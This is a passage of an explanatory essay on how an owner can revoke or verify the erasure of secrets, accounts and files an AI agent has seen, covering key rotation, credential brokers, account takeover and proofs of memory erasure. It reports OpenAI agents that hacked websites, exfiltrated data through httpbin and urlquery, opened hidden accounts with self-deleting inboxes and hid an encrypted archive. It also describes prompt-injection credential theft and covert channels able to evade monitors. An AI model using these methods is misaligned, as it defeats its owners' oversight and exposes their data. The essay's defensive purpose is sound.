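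NIST suggests replacing a private signing key after one to three years and a master key after about a year. For a key that encrypts large volumes of data in a short time, it suggests a day or a week. If the volumes are smaller, the owner can encrypt with the key for up to two years and use it to decrypt stored data for up to three more. NIST describes all of these as rough guidelines. They come from the 2020 edition of its guidance, and Barker and Barker (2025) have drafted a replacement.

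If an agent needs a credential for one afternoon, the cloud credential issued in July, which expired after about six hours, is a better model than one that lasts a year. But changing secrets more often is not always safer. NIST warns that when people distribute keys by hand, each change is another chance to expose one, so changing them less often but more carefully may be better.

Many owners do not change even the secrets they have accidentally published. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026 it retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Of the secrets it found in 2025, GitGuardian reported that 77% were still valid.

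These counts come from GitGuardian, which sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Its sample also leaves out secrets it could not test automatically, which it says make up 46% of the critical ones. And someone who has left a password in public code for four years may not know it is there, whereas the wholesaler knows what its agent saw. Still, GitGuardian's explanation that owners put off rotation for fear of an outage fits the four steps above, since an outage happens when owners refuse the old secret before every legitimate user has the new one. Anyone who relies on rotation after an agent's job should therefore work out before the job starts who uses the secret.

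### Secrets that have to stay the same

Some secrets are very hard to replace. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives the examples of long-lived signing keys, medical records and Coca-Cola's formula. It proposes splitting the secret into shares, storing them on different servers and repeatedly changing the shares while keeping the secret the same.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

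f(x) = 7 + 3x,

and gives the servers its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points fix the line and so reveal the 7, but a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that a single share gives no information at all.) A week later, the servers add a random line that passes through zero, say 5x. The new line is 7 + 8x and the new shares are 15, 23 and 31.

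An intruder who stole the 10 from the first server last week and steals the 23 from the second server this week will draw a line through points from different weeks, and it will cross the axis at −3 instead of at the secret. In the full protocol, each server contributes its own random line, so no server alone knows the total change. Herzberg and colleagues calculate that if a secret must last five years, renewing its shares every week gives an intruder one week, instead of five years, to break into enough servers.

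If an agent has seen one share, renewal makes that share useless without changing the secret. Renewal doesn't help if the agent has seen the whole secret, or two shares from the same week. The servers must also erase their old shares, because an intruder who found last week's shares on two servers could combine them to recover the secret. Renewal therefore still depends on erasure, but on machines that the owner controls.

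Herzberg and colleagues also assume that the owner can remove an intruder from a server, for example by rebooting it. If the intruder is present during a renewal, they count the server as compromised in both the old and new periods. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent would learn the new password if the agent still had access to the password manager on the day of the change.

### Recovering after an intruder has seen everything

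The hardest case is when the intruder has copied every secret a legitimate user has. Any message that gives the user a new secret then seems to give it to the intruder too. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, in *On Post-Compromise Security* (2016), were the first to define the security still possible in such cases, and they showed how to achieve it.

The method relies on the intruder missing something. Two parties, Alice and Bob, keep a shared secret s and change it each time they communicate:

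new s = H(old s, r).

Here r is a fresh random secret that Alice and Bob agree on in that session, and H is a function whose output nobody can predict without knowing both inputs. They can agree on r using Diffie–Hellman, a standard technique in which each sends a value made from a private random number. Someone who only overhears the two values cannot work out r. So an intruder who copies everything today but does not interfere with tomorrow's session cannot work out the new s or the keys that Alice and Bob derive from it.

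One clean session is enough to recover, but Alice and Bob have to remember its result. In *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, Garratt (2018) proves that no protocol can recover if it carries nothing over from one session to the next. In such a protocol, Bob's replies depend only on his long-term key, public information and new random numbers. An intruder who has copied the key can choose random numbers as well as Bob can, so Alice cannot tell the intruder from Bob.

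Features that help honest users can also prevent recovery. People lose their phones and restore old backups, and a messaging app has to let them back into their conversations. The Signal app therefore allows someone with a user's long-term secrets to start a new session, even if all the existing sessions have recovered from a theft. *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (Cremers, Medinger and Naska, 2024) proves that no system that must survive certain losses of this kind can give its users full post-compromise security.

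A "forgotten password" page presents the same difficulty. If anyone who can answer three security questions can get into the wholesaler's database, and the agent has read the answers, it can get back in after every password change. The wholesaler can change the answers or remove the page, but then it needs another way to help staff who really have forgotten their passwords. This could be a visit to the office, which would be harder for the agent to imitate.

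### Letting an agent use a secret without seeing it

All this work is unnecessary if the agent never sees the secret. A hardware security module is a device that stores a key and signs or decrypts data on request without releasing the key. When the job is over, the owner stops accepting the agent's requests. If the device works as intended, the agent has no copy of the key to give back.

But an agent does not need to steal a key if the hardware security module (HSM) holding it will sign anything the agent submits, as the title of Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* indicates. Some cryptocurrency companies therefore add rules inside the module, such as requiring several people to approve a transaction or limiting how many it will sign in an hour.

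An agent can also collect signatures to use later. Garratt considers a simple protocol in which Alice proves who she is by signing a Diffie–Hellman value. An intruder with brief access to her module chooses a private number, has the module sign the matching value and keeps the signature. The intruder can then use it to impersonate her long after losing access. Bob can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and requiring Alice's signature to cover it, since a signature made earlier won't include the new number. The wholesaler should similarly check whether its agent could have obtained a token that stays valid after the job ends.

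Software can do much the same for passwords and API keys. A credential broker is a program that sits between the agent and an outside service and adds the secret to each outgoing request. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists versions from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early design of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on long tasks. In that design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same software container as the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to hide instructions in something Claude read and persuade it to look at its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions.

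Anthropic moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox where Claude's code runs. When Claude uses an outside tool, its call goes to a proxy, which receives a token associated with the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service. For code repositories, Anthropic connects the access token while setting up the sandbox, so Claude can download and upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic says tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but it does not explain where this one is afterwards.

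The vault can also replace some secrets automatically. Many services issue a short-lived access token together with a longer-lived refresh token, which works like a root secret because it can obtain more access tokens. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that Anthropic can renew an expired access token on the user's behalf. Nobody can change the address for these renewal requests after the credential is stored, which prevents anyone from redirecting the refresh token to their own server.

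Some command-line programs expect to find a key in an environment variable, a named value that any program in the sandbox can read. For these programs, Anthropic substitutes the real secret when a request goes out. Under the "unrestricted" setting, it does this for every host that the session's network policy allows. If one of those hosts sends back a copy of each request it receives, as some debugging sites do, the agent could read the key in the reply unless something removed it first. The owner can avoid most of this risk by allowing the session to reach only the service that needs the key.

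Even when the broker works perfectly, the agent can do anything the credential allows. If the credential allows deleting orders, the agent can delete them through the proxy. Anthropic did not want to rely on narrow permissions to make a stolen token harmless, because that would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with the token. But narrow permissions still limit what the agent can do through the proxy, so the wholesaler has good reason to use them.

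The agent may also be able to obtain a secret of its own. Some services let a user create new API keys and show each new key in the reply. An agent with a brokered credential could request a key this way and then use it without the broker. Removing the original credential from the vault would not cancel the new key, so the wholesaler also has to check the service's list of keys and cancel any that the agent created.

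Using a broker also means trusting whoever runs it. Anthropic's API never returns the sensitive parts of a stored credential, but the wholesaler cannot inspect the proxy to confirm that the agent never saw them. The wholesaler can still rotate the credential after the job and test that the service refuses the old one. This protects it even if the broker leaked the old credential.

The broker does not hide the information that the credential protects. If the agent asks for the customer list, the proxy adds the password and the agent receives the full list. Anthropic keeps a durable log of everything that happens in a session so that an agent can reread earlier events. The list could remain in that log after the wholesaler changes the password.

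## Accounts the agent has opened on other services

The wholesaler can change its database password because it runs the database, but only the data-cleaning service can shut the agent out of the account the agent opened there. The service takes instructions from the account's holder, and its records list the agent as the holder. The wholesaler may not even know the account exists. Any password the agent has read came from the wholesaler's own systems, which the wholesaler can search, but an agent with web access can open an account on almost any site.

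Accounts are easier to deal with than copied files, because the service can transfer or close them. The hard part is finding each account and removing every way into it.

A legal right to an account does not give the owner control of it. *Who Owns an Employee's Twitter and Other Online Accounts* (2011), by the law firm Proskauer, describes an employer that sued an employee over a Twitter account. The court let the employer pursue its claims that the password and the followers' names were trade secrets, and that the employee had wrongly refused to give up the account. The employee kept control of the account in the meantime.

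### What ties an account to its holder

Suppose the agent tells the wholesaler about the data-cleaning account and hands over the password. The wholesaler logs in and changes it. Five minutes later, the agent clicks "forgotten password", the service sends a reset link to the agent's e-mail address, and the agent takes back control of the account by choosing a new password.

The recovery address is only one of the things that can survive a change of password.

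| What the agent still has | What it may be able to do | What the wholesaler has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The recovery address | Reset the password | Replace the address with its own |
| An open session | Carry on without logging in again | End all sessions |
| A linked phone or code-generating app | Receive login codes and pass identity checks | Remove it and register its own |
| An API key or connected program | Read and upload data | Cancel each key and connection |
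| A second user on the account | Log in under another name | Remove that user |
| A linked payment card | Persuade support staff that it is the customer | Replace the card |

The agent can undo some of these steps while the wholesaler is working on the others. Some services also send the old e-mail address a link to reverse the change. If the wholesaler distrusts the agent, it should first ask the service to freeze the account. If nobody needs the account, closing it is simpler, but some services reopen a closed account if its holder logs in within a few weeks. Closure may also leave the files the agent uploaded in place.

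The service's support staff can override all of these settings, but they have to decide whom to believe. The Daily Dot reported that Twitter at first turned away Daniel Jones, who had lost the account @blanket to a hijacker, because he was writing from an e-mail address that didn't match the one on the account. Twitter later restored the account. The wholesaler would also be writing from an address that the data-cleaning service had never seen. Staff can also give an account to the wrong person. Vice's *Did Twitter Help Vox Media Steal a Clippers Twitter Account* reports that a Vox Media executive got into a sports blogger's account, which had nearly 10,000 followers, and changed the login details.

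### The accounts that Asymmetric Security looked for

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be for outsiders to trace such accounts. It describes 48 hours' work by the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, which used only public data to investigate agents linked to OpenAI. The company examined activity between March and September 2026 that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. The agents seem to have started on ordinary research, such as looking up Australian prescription statistics. When they had trouble getting data from inside their sandbox, the restricted environment they ran in, they turned to outside services.

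Asymmetric had posted initial findings three days earlier. According to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, these findings covered the period up to 20 September and reported that the agents had accessed data from 55 websites. Smalley includes the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among the 55, but the full report states only that the agents probed those two sites. The figure counts websites the agents targeted, not accounts they opened.

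Majid and colleagues found that agents had tried to open accounts with disposable e-mail services, browser platforms and services that scan websites. A temporary mailbox can receive the confirmation messages that other services send to new users, so an agent can use one mailbox to open several more accounts. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, says that some attempts succeeded. The agents opened private accounts on a service that analyses websites, which hid their searches. They also created temporary inboxes, including one that would delete itself after 48 hours.

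When such an inbox disappears, so do the messages that would have shown where the agent had signed up. The owner also cannot take over the accounts through password-reset links, because nobody can receive them at that address. An agent that still has a password or an open session can keep using the accounts.

Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents meant to cover their tracks. The 48-hour limit is weak evidence of intent, because some mailbox services set it for everyone. Product Hunt's *Boomlify* (2025), a launch notice for one such service, describes free addresses that last 48 hours unless the user extends them. Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out from public information that the agents had reached sensitive data. When Smalley's article appeared, no outside expert had confirmed Asymmetric's findings.

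OpenAI told AFP that most of the activity it had reviewed involved "routine research tasks", and that its models often turn to government websites as authoritative sources. It told the Financial Times that it was investigating. In its published replies, OpenAI discussed what the agents were reading but did not say which accounts they opened or whether anyone has closed them.

OpenAI can search private records that Asymmetric could not see, but it has roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of them to review, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

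### Finding accounts that the agent has not reported

The wholesaler can start by asking the agent which accounts it opened. An honest agent's list may save a lot of work, but the wholesaler needs other sources to find any accounts the agent left out.

If the agent's operator records every connection that leaves its machines, the record should include the visit to the data-cleaning service. But web traffic is normally encrypted, and unless the operator decrypts it, the record shows little more than the site's name and the amount of data transferred. Opening an account therefore looks much like reading a few pages.

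An agent can also have another service visit a website for it. The agents that Asymmetric studied used httpbin, a tool for testing websites, to turn a specially written link into a web page containing their own program. They then submitted the link to urlquery, which opens links in its own browser and publishes a report on each. The browser ran the program, which fetched data from another website and put it in the page's title. The agents then read the title in the report. A record of the agents' own connections could show httpbin and urlquery but not the website the data came from. If an agent signed up for an account through someone else's browser, the same record would not show which service the account was with.

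The search also has to go back far enough. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that the research lab Transluce found strong evidence of similar activity in March and weaker evidence from November 2025. OpenAI had not disclosed any suspicious activity that early.

Confirmation e-mails are more useful, provided the wholesaler prepares before the job starts. It can require the agent to sign up only with addresses at a domain the wholesaler owns, and keep a copy of all incoming mail where the agent cannot delete it. Each confirmation e-mail then reveals a new account. The wholesaler also controls the recovery address, so it can often take over the account by requesting a new password. Clova.Email sells a version of this. An AI assistant can create an address for each sign-up and read the code that arrives, and business customers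 can use their own domain. The wholesaler should keep the addresses after the job ends, because an account can stay open long after a temporary mailbox has closed.

This method misses any account the agent opens with a different mailbox, and any service that sends no confirmation. It can also miss accounts the agent opened with a button such as "Sign in with Google", because the new service may rely on the Google account and send nothing. Card statements will reveal some of the missed accounts, but only if the agent paid for something.

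The wholesaler can also ask services whether they have an account for the agent. Asking sometimes reveals more than expected. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI discovered the link between its own test and the July breach only after asking Hugging Face about exposed credentials. But the wholesaler has to know which services to ask, and a service may refuse to discuss an account with anyone but its registered holder. Twitter told Jones that, for privacy reasons, it could not say more about the e-mail address on his account.

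Services may not know they have anything to look for. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on several public wikis, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. In the same story, a researcher said "We have no idea how much is out there" and cautioned that every estimate of the activity was incomplete.

The search would be much easier if agents identified themselves when they signed up. Sabin, in *Future of Cybersecurity*, reports that security vendors want every agent to have an identity that companies can manage. If the wholesaler's agent had to present a signed identifier naming its operator, a service could list every account opened under that identifier and close them together. This would not cover accounts on services that did not ask for an identifier, or accounts the agent opened while posing as a person. One of the agents in Asymmetric's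 investigation posted on a wiki as "ResearchHelperY", a name that does not identify who was running it.

Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many accounts are still missing. Suppose the traffic records reveal 12 accounts and the confirmation e-mails reveal 10, with 8 appearing in both. The e-mails reveal 8 of the 12 accounts in the traffic records, or two-thirds. If they reveal two-thirds of all accounts, there are about 15 in total. The wholesaler has found 14 different accounts, so about one is missing. This calculation assumes that an account missed by one search is no more likely than any other account to be missed by the second. But both searches would miss accounts the agent opened through someone else's browser with a disposable mailbox, so the estimate would leave them out, however many there were.

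### Proving that one no longer controls an account

After the wholesaler takes over the data-cleaning account, the agent's operator may want to prove that the agent can no longer get in. To do so, the operator has to show that someone else controls every way into the account. An account holder can prove access by posting a message the verifier has just chosen, but failing to post it doesn't prove the agent has lost access, because the agent could fail on purpose.

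In 2024 the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a project at the blockchain company Flashbots, tried to show that people could give up a social-media account and leave an AI agent in sole control of it. The agent posted on X as @tee_hee_he. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, an article by the team, describes the method.

1. People opened a mailbox and an X account in the ordinary way, so at first they knew both passwords.
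2. They gave the passwords to a program running in an enclave, where the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read them.
3. The program replaced both passwords with random ones that it generated inside the enclave. It had to change the mailbox password too, because anyone who could read the mail could request a reset link from X.
4. The enclave's hardware signed a statement of which program was running. Outsiders could then check the program's published code for any way of revealing the new passwords.
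5. The agent wrote posts, and the program published them.

The method is rotation with the new secret hidden from everyone, including the people who ordered the change.

The evidence that the program had sole control has several gaps. X can reset the password or hand the account to someone else, whatever the program does, and the company that runs the mailbox can read a reset link when it arrives. A session, connected app or phone number left over from the original sign-up could let a person back in unless the program removed it. The guarantee of sole control was also temporary, because the team had the program release the passwords after a delay so that the accounts would not be lost for good. Anyone who broke into the enclave could take the passwords. Even if none of this happened, people could still influence the posts through the instructions and messages they gave the agent.

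The wholesaler gains little from an enclave for the data-cleaning account, because it can take over the account itself and check the service's list of sessions, keys and users. An enclave is useful when the wholesaler has to convince someone else that nobody, including its own staff, can log in.

An agent can also use an enclave to mislead someone who receives an account. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes key encumbrance, in which a program controls a private key and restricts who may use it and for what. A voter could rent a key to a briber, and the program would let the briber vote and prevent the voter from overriding the choice. A group of computers that jointly held the key could enforce the same rules, though less practically. An agent could give the wholesaler a cryptocurrency wallet that made payments normally while a hidden program kept other uses of the key for the agent.

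As a defence, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues proposed the proof of complete knowledge in *Complete Knowledge* (2023), which shows that someone can use a key without restriction. An ordinary proof of knowledge shows only that they can get the key used, which an encumbered key also allows. According to *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a proof of complete knowledge works by showing that the holder has revealed the whole key to an eavesdropper or could have done so. A properly built encumbered wallet cannot produce this proof, because its restrictions would stop working if the key leaked.

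Kelkar and colleagues designed two versions. One uses the specialised chips that mine Bitcoin, and the other uses an enclave that certifies that its user can obtain the key. *DAO Decentralization* suggests that the enclaves in mobile phones could soon make the enclave version practical if checking their signatures on a blockchain becomes cheap.

Such a proof would assure the wholesaler that the wallet had no hidden restrictions, but not that the agent had given it up, because an agent that could have shown the wallet's key to an eavesdropper could also have copied it.

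The owner of an ordinary cryptocurrency account usually cannot change its key, so the wholesaler should move the money to a new wallet with a key the agent has never seen. The agent could still spend anything customers later sent to the old address, so the wholesaler also has to tell them about the new one.

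## Copied files, and proofs that a memory has been erased

If the agent has seen the key to a wallet, the wholesaler can move the money out. It can't do anything similar for a copied customer list, so it needs evidence that no copy remains within the agent's reach. Researchers have found two ways to produce such evidence, both under strict conditions. Proofs of secure erasure leave no room on a device for a copy, and quantum certified deletion starts with information that nobody can copy. Each method makes a different premise of the argument against verification false.

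### Filling a device with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a protocol for clearing malicious software out of cheap wireless sensors without sending someone to each one. Each sensor has n bits of writable memory and a small read-only area. The protocol has four steps.

1. The verifier chooses n random bits and sends them. A program in the read-only area writes each bit to its own place in memory, overwriting whatever was there.
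2. A second read-only program reads the bits and sends them all back.
3. The verifier compares the two strings. If they match, it sends the software that the device should run next.
4. The device confirms that the new software has arrived intact.

A dishonest device can run some other program, but it still has only n bits of memory. Suppose it has four bits and uses one of them to keep a secret. The three remaining bits can be in eight different states, and in each state the device can send back only one string. The verifier's data could be any of sixteen equally likely strings, so the device is right at most half the time. In general, a device that keeps a k-bit secret is k bits short and passes with a probability of at most

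2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k).

A device that keeps 20 bits passes about once in a million attempts, and one that keeps a 128-bit key passes about once in 3 × 10^38. Compression doesn't help, because random data has no pattern to exploit. If the verifier reads back every bit, the odds don't depend on the size of the memory, so a large computer is no better at hiding a key than a small sensor. For a secret as small as one yes-or-no fact, the verifier can run the protocol ten times with new data, which reduces the device's chance of passing every time to 1 in 1,024.

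Sending all the random data back to the verifier is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a keyed digest, which depends on a key as well as on the data. The key is the last bits of the random data, so the device can't start computing the digest until it has received and stored everything else. If the digest had no key, the device could compute it as the data arrived and store almost none of the data. In Perito and Tsudik's test, sending 644 KB to a sensor by radio took about 59 seconds, and the fastest keyed digest took another 28 seconds to compute.

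The verifier can save more time by checking a random sample of the memory. Perito and Tsudik consider a sensor with 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes. If malware occupies 51 blocks and the verifier checks 512, their formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching it (the paper prints 99.94%). But a 128-bit key takes up only 16 bytes, an eighth of one block, and the same check would miss it about nine times in ten.

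The device also needs working memory to run the protocol, and the random data can't fill that memory while it is in use. The simplest version needs 200 bytes, enough to hold twelve 128-bit keys. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the digest. Its correct contents depend only on what the verifier has sent, so the verifier can predict them.

### Sending a seed instead

*One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) describes a way to send much less data, using functions that have a short description but need a lot of memory to compute. A device cannot compute such a function with less than a set amount of storage, but can with slightly more. The verifier sends a short random seed that selects one of these functions, and a correct answer shows that the device used nearly all its memory to compute it.

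The construction uses a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The device labels each point by hashing the point's number together with the labels of the points whose arrows lead to it. If arrows lead from points 1 and 2 to point 3, then

label 3 = H(3, label 1, label 2),

where H is a hash function chosen by the seed. The device needs both earlier labels in memory when it computes the third. It can then discard them, but it has to compute them again if a later point needs them. Researchers treat this as a game in which a pebble on a point stands for a stored label. On a well-chosen graph, a player with too few pebbles can never reach the last point.

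The drawback is that computing time grows with the square of the memory, so doubling the memory quadruples the time. According to *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders*, this is the best known construction in which a device with too little memory can do no better than guess, apart from sending as much data as the memory holds. Karvelas and Kiayias designed a faster protocol in 2014, but its guarantee is much weaker. The best known way to compute their function fills the whole memory, but their proof rules out only devices that use less than 1/32 of it.

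### Help from outside

All these protocols assume that the device communicates only with the verifier while it answers. Otherwise, the device could easily cheat by sending the random data to another computer, keeping its secret, and fetching the data when the verifier asks for it.

Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the device's other radio links so that it cannot get outside help. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some frequencies. The alternative is to let the device talk to helpers but require answers too quickly for a distant helper to supply them. Trujillo-Rasua proved, in a formal model, that no protocol can succeed if the helper may be right beside the verifier, but that one exists if the helper must stay some minimum distance away, however small.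 The proof did not establish how likely a cheating device was to pass.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, calculated that probability for protocols with timed questions. In the simplest one, the verifier fills the device's memory with random data, divided into m blocks. It then picks a block at random, asks for it and times the reply. It does this r times, and rejects the device if any reply is wrong or late. A device that keeps k bits for itself passes with a probability of at most

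(1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(−k).

The second term is the chance of guessing, as before. The first is the chance that none of the r questions is about a particular block, and for small secrets it is far larger. Suppose a device has 8 KB of memory in 256 blocks of 32 bytes. Discarding one block makes room for two 128-bit keys. If the verifier asks 71 questions, the device passes (255/256)^71 of the time, or about 76%. Reducing that to one in a thousand would take 1,765 questions.

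The verifier has to choose afresh from all 256 blocks for each question, so that any block may come up again. Asking for each block exactly once would be much worse when the device has a helper. The device starts with its secret and 255 of the blocks. Unless the first question is about the missing block, the device answers it, discards the block it has just sent, and gets the missing block from the helper before the next question. It can then answer everything else, because the verifier won't ask for the discarded block again, so it passes 255 times out of 256. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier timed protocol, where a device could discard data that later questions could no longer involve.

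They also designed versions in which the device fills its memory with labels computed from a seed and a graph. The graph ensures that recomputing a missing label takes longer than the time allowed for a reply.

### How long it takes on real devices

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. The table gives total times for five of the protocols on two of the devices, using the fastest hash function in each case. The CC2652 is the faster processor and has special hardware for hashing.

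| Protocol | What the verifier sends first | Resists a distant helper | Memory it guarantees to erase | 8 KB on the CC2652 | 2 KB on the F5529 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Random data | No | All | 23.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | A seed | No | All | 1.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | A seed | No | 1/32 | 1.3 s | 16.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, simplest version | Random data | Yes | 90% | 29.7 s | 6.8 s |
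| Bursuc and colleagues, fastest graph version | A seed | Yes | 90% | 7.2 s | 18.3 s |

No protocol was fastest in every case. Sending random data was slow on the CC2652 because its newer version of Bluetooth added a delay to every message, and computing labels was slow on the weaker processor. The method with quadratic running time did surprisingly well, but at 8 KB it was already getting slower relative to the others.

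The 90% figure comes from asking 71 timed questions and accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. The remaining tenth of an 8 KB memory could hold 51 keys of 128 bits each. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of questions, which Gil-Pons and colleagues consider inefficient.

Their experiments measured speed and did not clean the devices. Each program erased a fixed array of 2 to 8 KB, while the CC2652 has 440 KB of memory, so a copy elsewhere on the chip would have survived. Even a run that erased all of the memory would show only that the device's own software can no longer read the old data. Disk-wiping standards address whether a laboratory could recover traces from the hardware.

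### Wiping the machines an agent ran on

An AI agent usually runs on much larger computers. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey tried the seeded, timed method on such hardware, as part of a system for checking that an AI data centre is not running undeclared work. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and an entire attached disk. From speeds measured on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

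Including 15 TB of disks could increase the time to more than 24 hours. Many disks write quickly only until a small, fast area fills up. A 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second averaged about 160 MB per second when filled completely.

Much of the computing goes into labels that are then thrown away, because the program stores only labels that are hard to recompute. A cheating machine could discard an easy label and recompute it when asked. Filling 130 GiB of memory using a single large graph would have taken 61 hours, with about 2,000 labels computed for every one stored. Splitting the memory among many smaller graphs is much faster, but it also makes a missing label easier to recompute. The processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond that samdorey allows for a reply, so recomputing a missing label has to take more hashes than that. The design sets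 the minimum at 65,536.

The wholesaler would first have to know how much memory there is. If the agent ran on a rented virtual machine, the wholesaler would see only the amount that the cloud company's software reports. If the software reports 32 GB and the machine has 64, the machine can store all the random data and still have half its memory free. Someone the wholesaler trusts would have to inspect the physical hardware, including the network switches, which also have memory.

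All the machines that could help one another must also be wiped together. If the wholesaler wiped one disk and then the next, the agent could move the customer list from the second to the first in between. The same applies to neighbouring servers. From its office, the wholesaler couldn't tell whether a block came from the agent's machine or the one beside it, because a message can cross a modern data centre in microseconds, while a reply to the office might take 20 milliseconds and vary by one or two milliseconds. To tell the machines apart, the wholesaler would need its own timing device inside the data centre.

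To wipe everything at once, the operator must first move its other customers' data elsewhere. If nobody checks what it moves, it could move the wholesaler's list too and restore it after the wipe. The operator also has to reload the agent's software and weights. The wholesaler can check those by recording their digests before the job and accepting only files that match. It cannot do the same for other customers' files, because they change from day to day.

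A proof of secure erasure shows only what a memory held at the time of the wipe, so the wholesaler also has to control outside communication by the agent from the moment the agent first reads the list. If the language model runs on another company's servers, every request containing customer names has already gone there, so the wholesaler has to include those servers too.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on every cable compute digests of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any digest and have a separate, private facility check it. A gateway removes signals that this check would miss, such as messages hidden in packet timing. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a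 small team of engineers for a few months.

Data can leave a building by routes other than its cables. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that inspectors would also continuously monitor who enters and leaves the building, which devices those people touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya's system is meant for an agreement between rival states. A wholesaler with one customer list could hardly pay for this monitoring, though a cloud company might offer it to many customers at once.

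### Why a 128-bit key is so hard to contain

Limits on memory and communication work better when the stolen data is larger. Suppose the wholesaler's customer list has 5,000 records of 200 bytes each, for a total of 1 MB, or 8 million bits. The agent sends e-mails as part of its job and can end each one with either "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", so it can use each e-mail to send one bit to an accomplice. Sending the list this way would take 8 million e-mails, but sending a 128-bit key would take only 128.

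A gateway that removes timing signals does not change the wording of messages. Cankaya's system would rerun a sample of the recorded work and compare the results. This could expose a hidden second program, but if the agent's own model chose the greetings, rerunning it on the same input would produce the same greetings, and the comparison would show no difference.

An agent can also keep access to a long file by keeping only the short key that decrypts it. In July, one of OpenAI's agents encrypted a 16 MB archive and posted it in a public dataset. If the wholesaler's agent had done this with the customer list, it would need to keep only a 16-byte key to recover the whole list. That key can be written as 32 letters and digits, which would fit in a file name, a calendar entry or a comment in a program.

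On a large server, the agent may be able to hide a copy without sending it anywhere else. samdorey hopes to get the memory that cannot be wiped, such as the part that holds the operating system, below 1 GiB. That would help detect a hidden AI model, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but 1 GiB can still hold about a thousand copies of the customer list or 67 million keys. The wholesaler would need another way to check this memory, such as comparing the operating system with a known original. For keys that its own systems accept, replacing them takes far less work than proving they were erased.

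### Encrypted messages that nobody can copy

A qubit is the smallest unit of quantum information. A single photon can carry one in its polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. The sender can encode a bit in the upright basis, using horizontal for 0 and vertical for 1, or in the diagonal basis, using the two slanting directions. Measuring the photon in the sender's basis gives the right bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original bit. Someone who doesn't know the basis therefore cannot reliably read the photon or copy it to try again.

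Broadbent and Islam built their 2019 encryption scheme on this. Suppose the wholesaler sends the agent one encrypted bit, a 0, along with four photons.

| Photon | Basis | Bit | Purpose | Result if the holder measures it diagonally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | 1 | Hides the message | Random |
| 2 | Diagonal | 0 | Checks deletion | 0 |
| 3 | Upright | 0 | Hides the message | Random |
| 4 | Diagonal | 1 | Checks deletion | 1 |

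The wholesaler combines the two upright bits (1 ⊕ 0 = 1) and uses the result to hide the message, 0 (0 ⊕ 1 = 1). It sends the agent this last 1 as an ordinary bit, together with the four photons. The wholesaler keeps the list of bases, which is the decryption key. If it later releases the key, the agent can measure photons 1 and 3 in the upright basis and combine those results with the ordinary bit to recover the 0.

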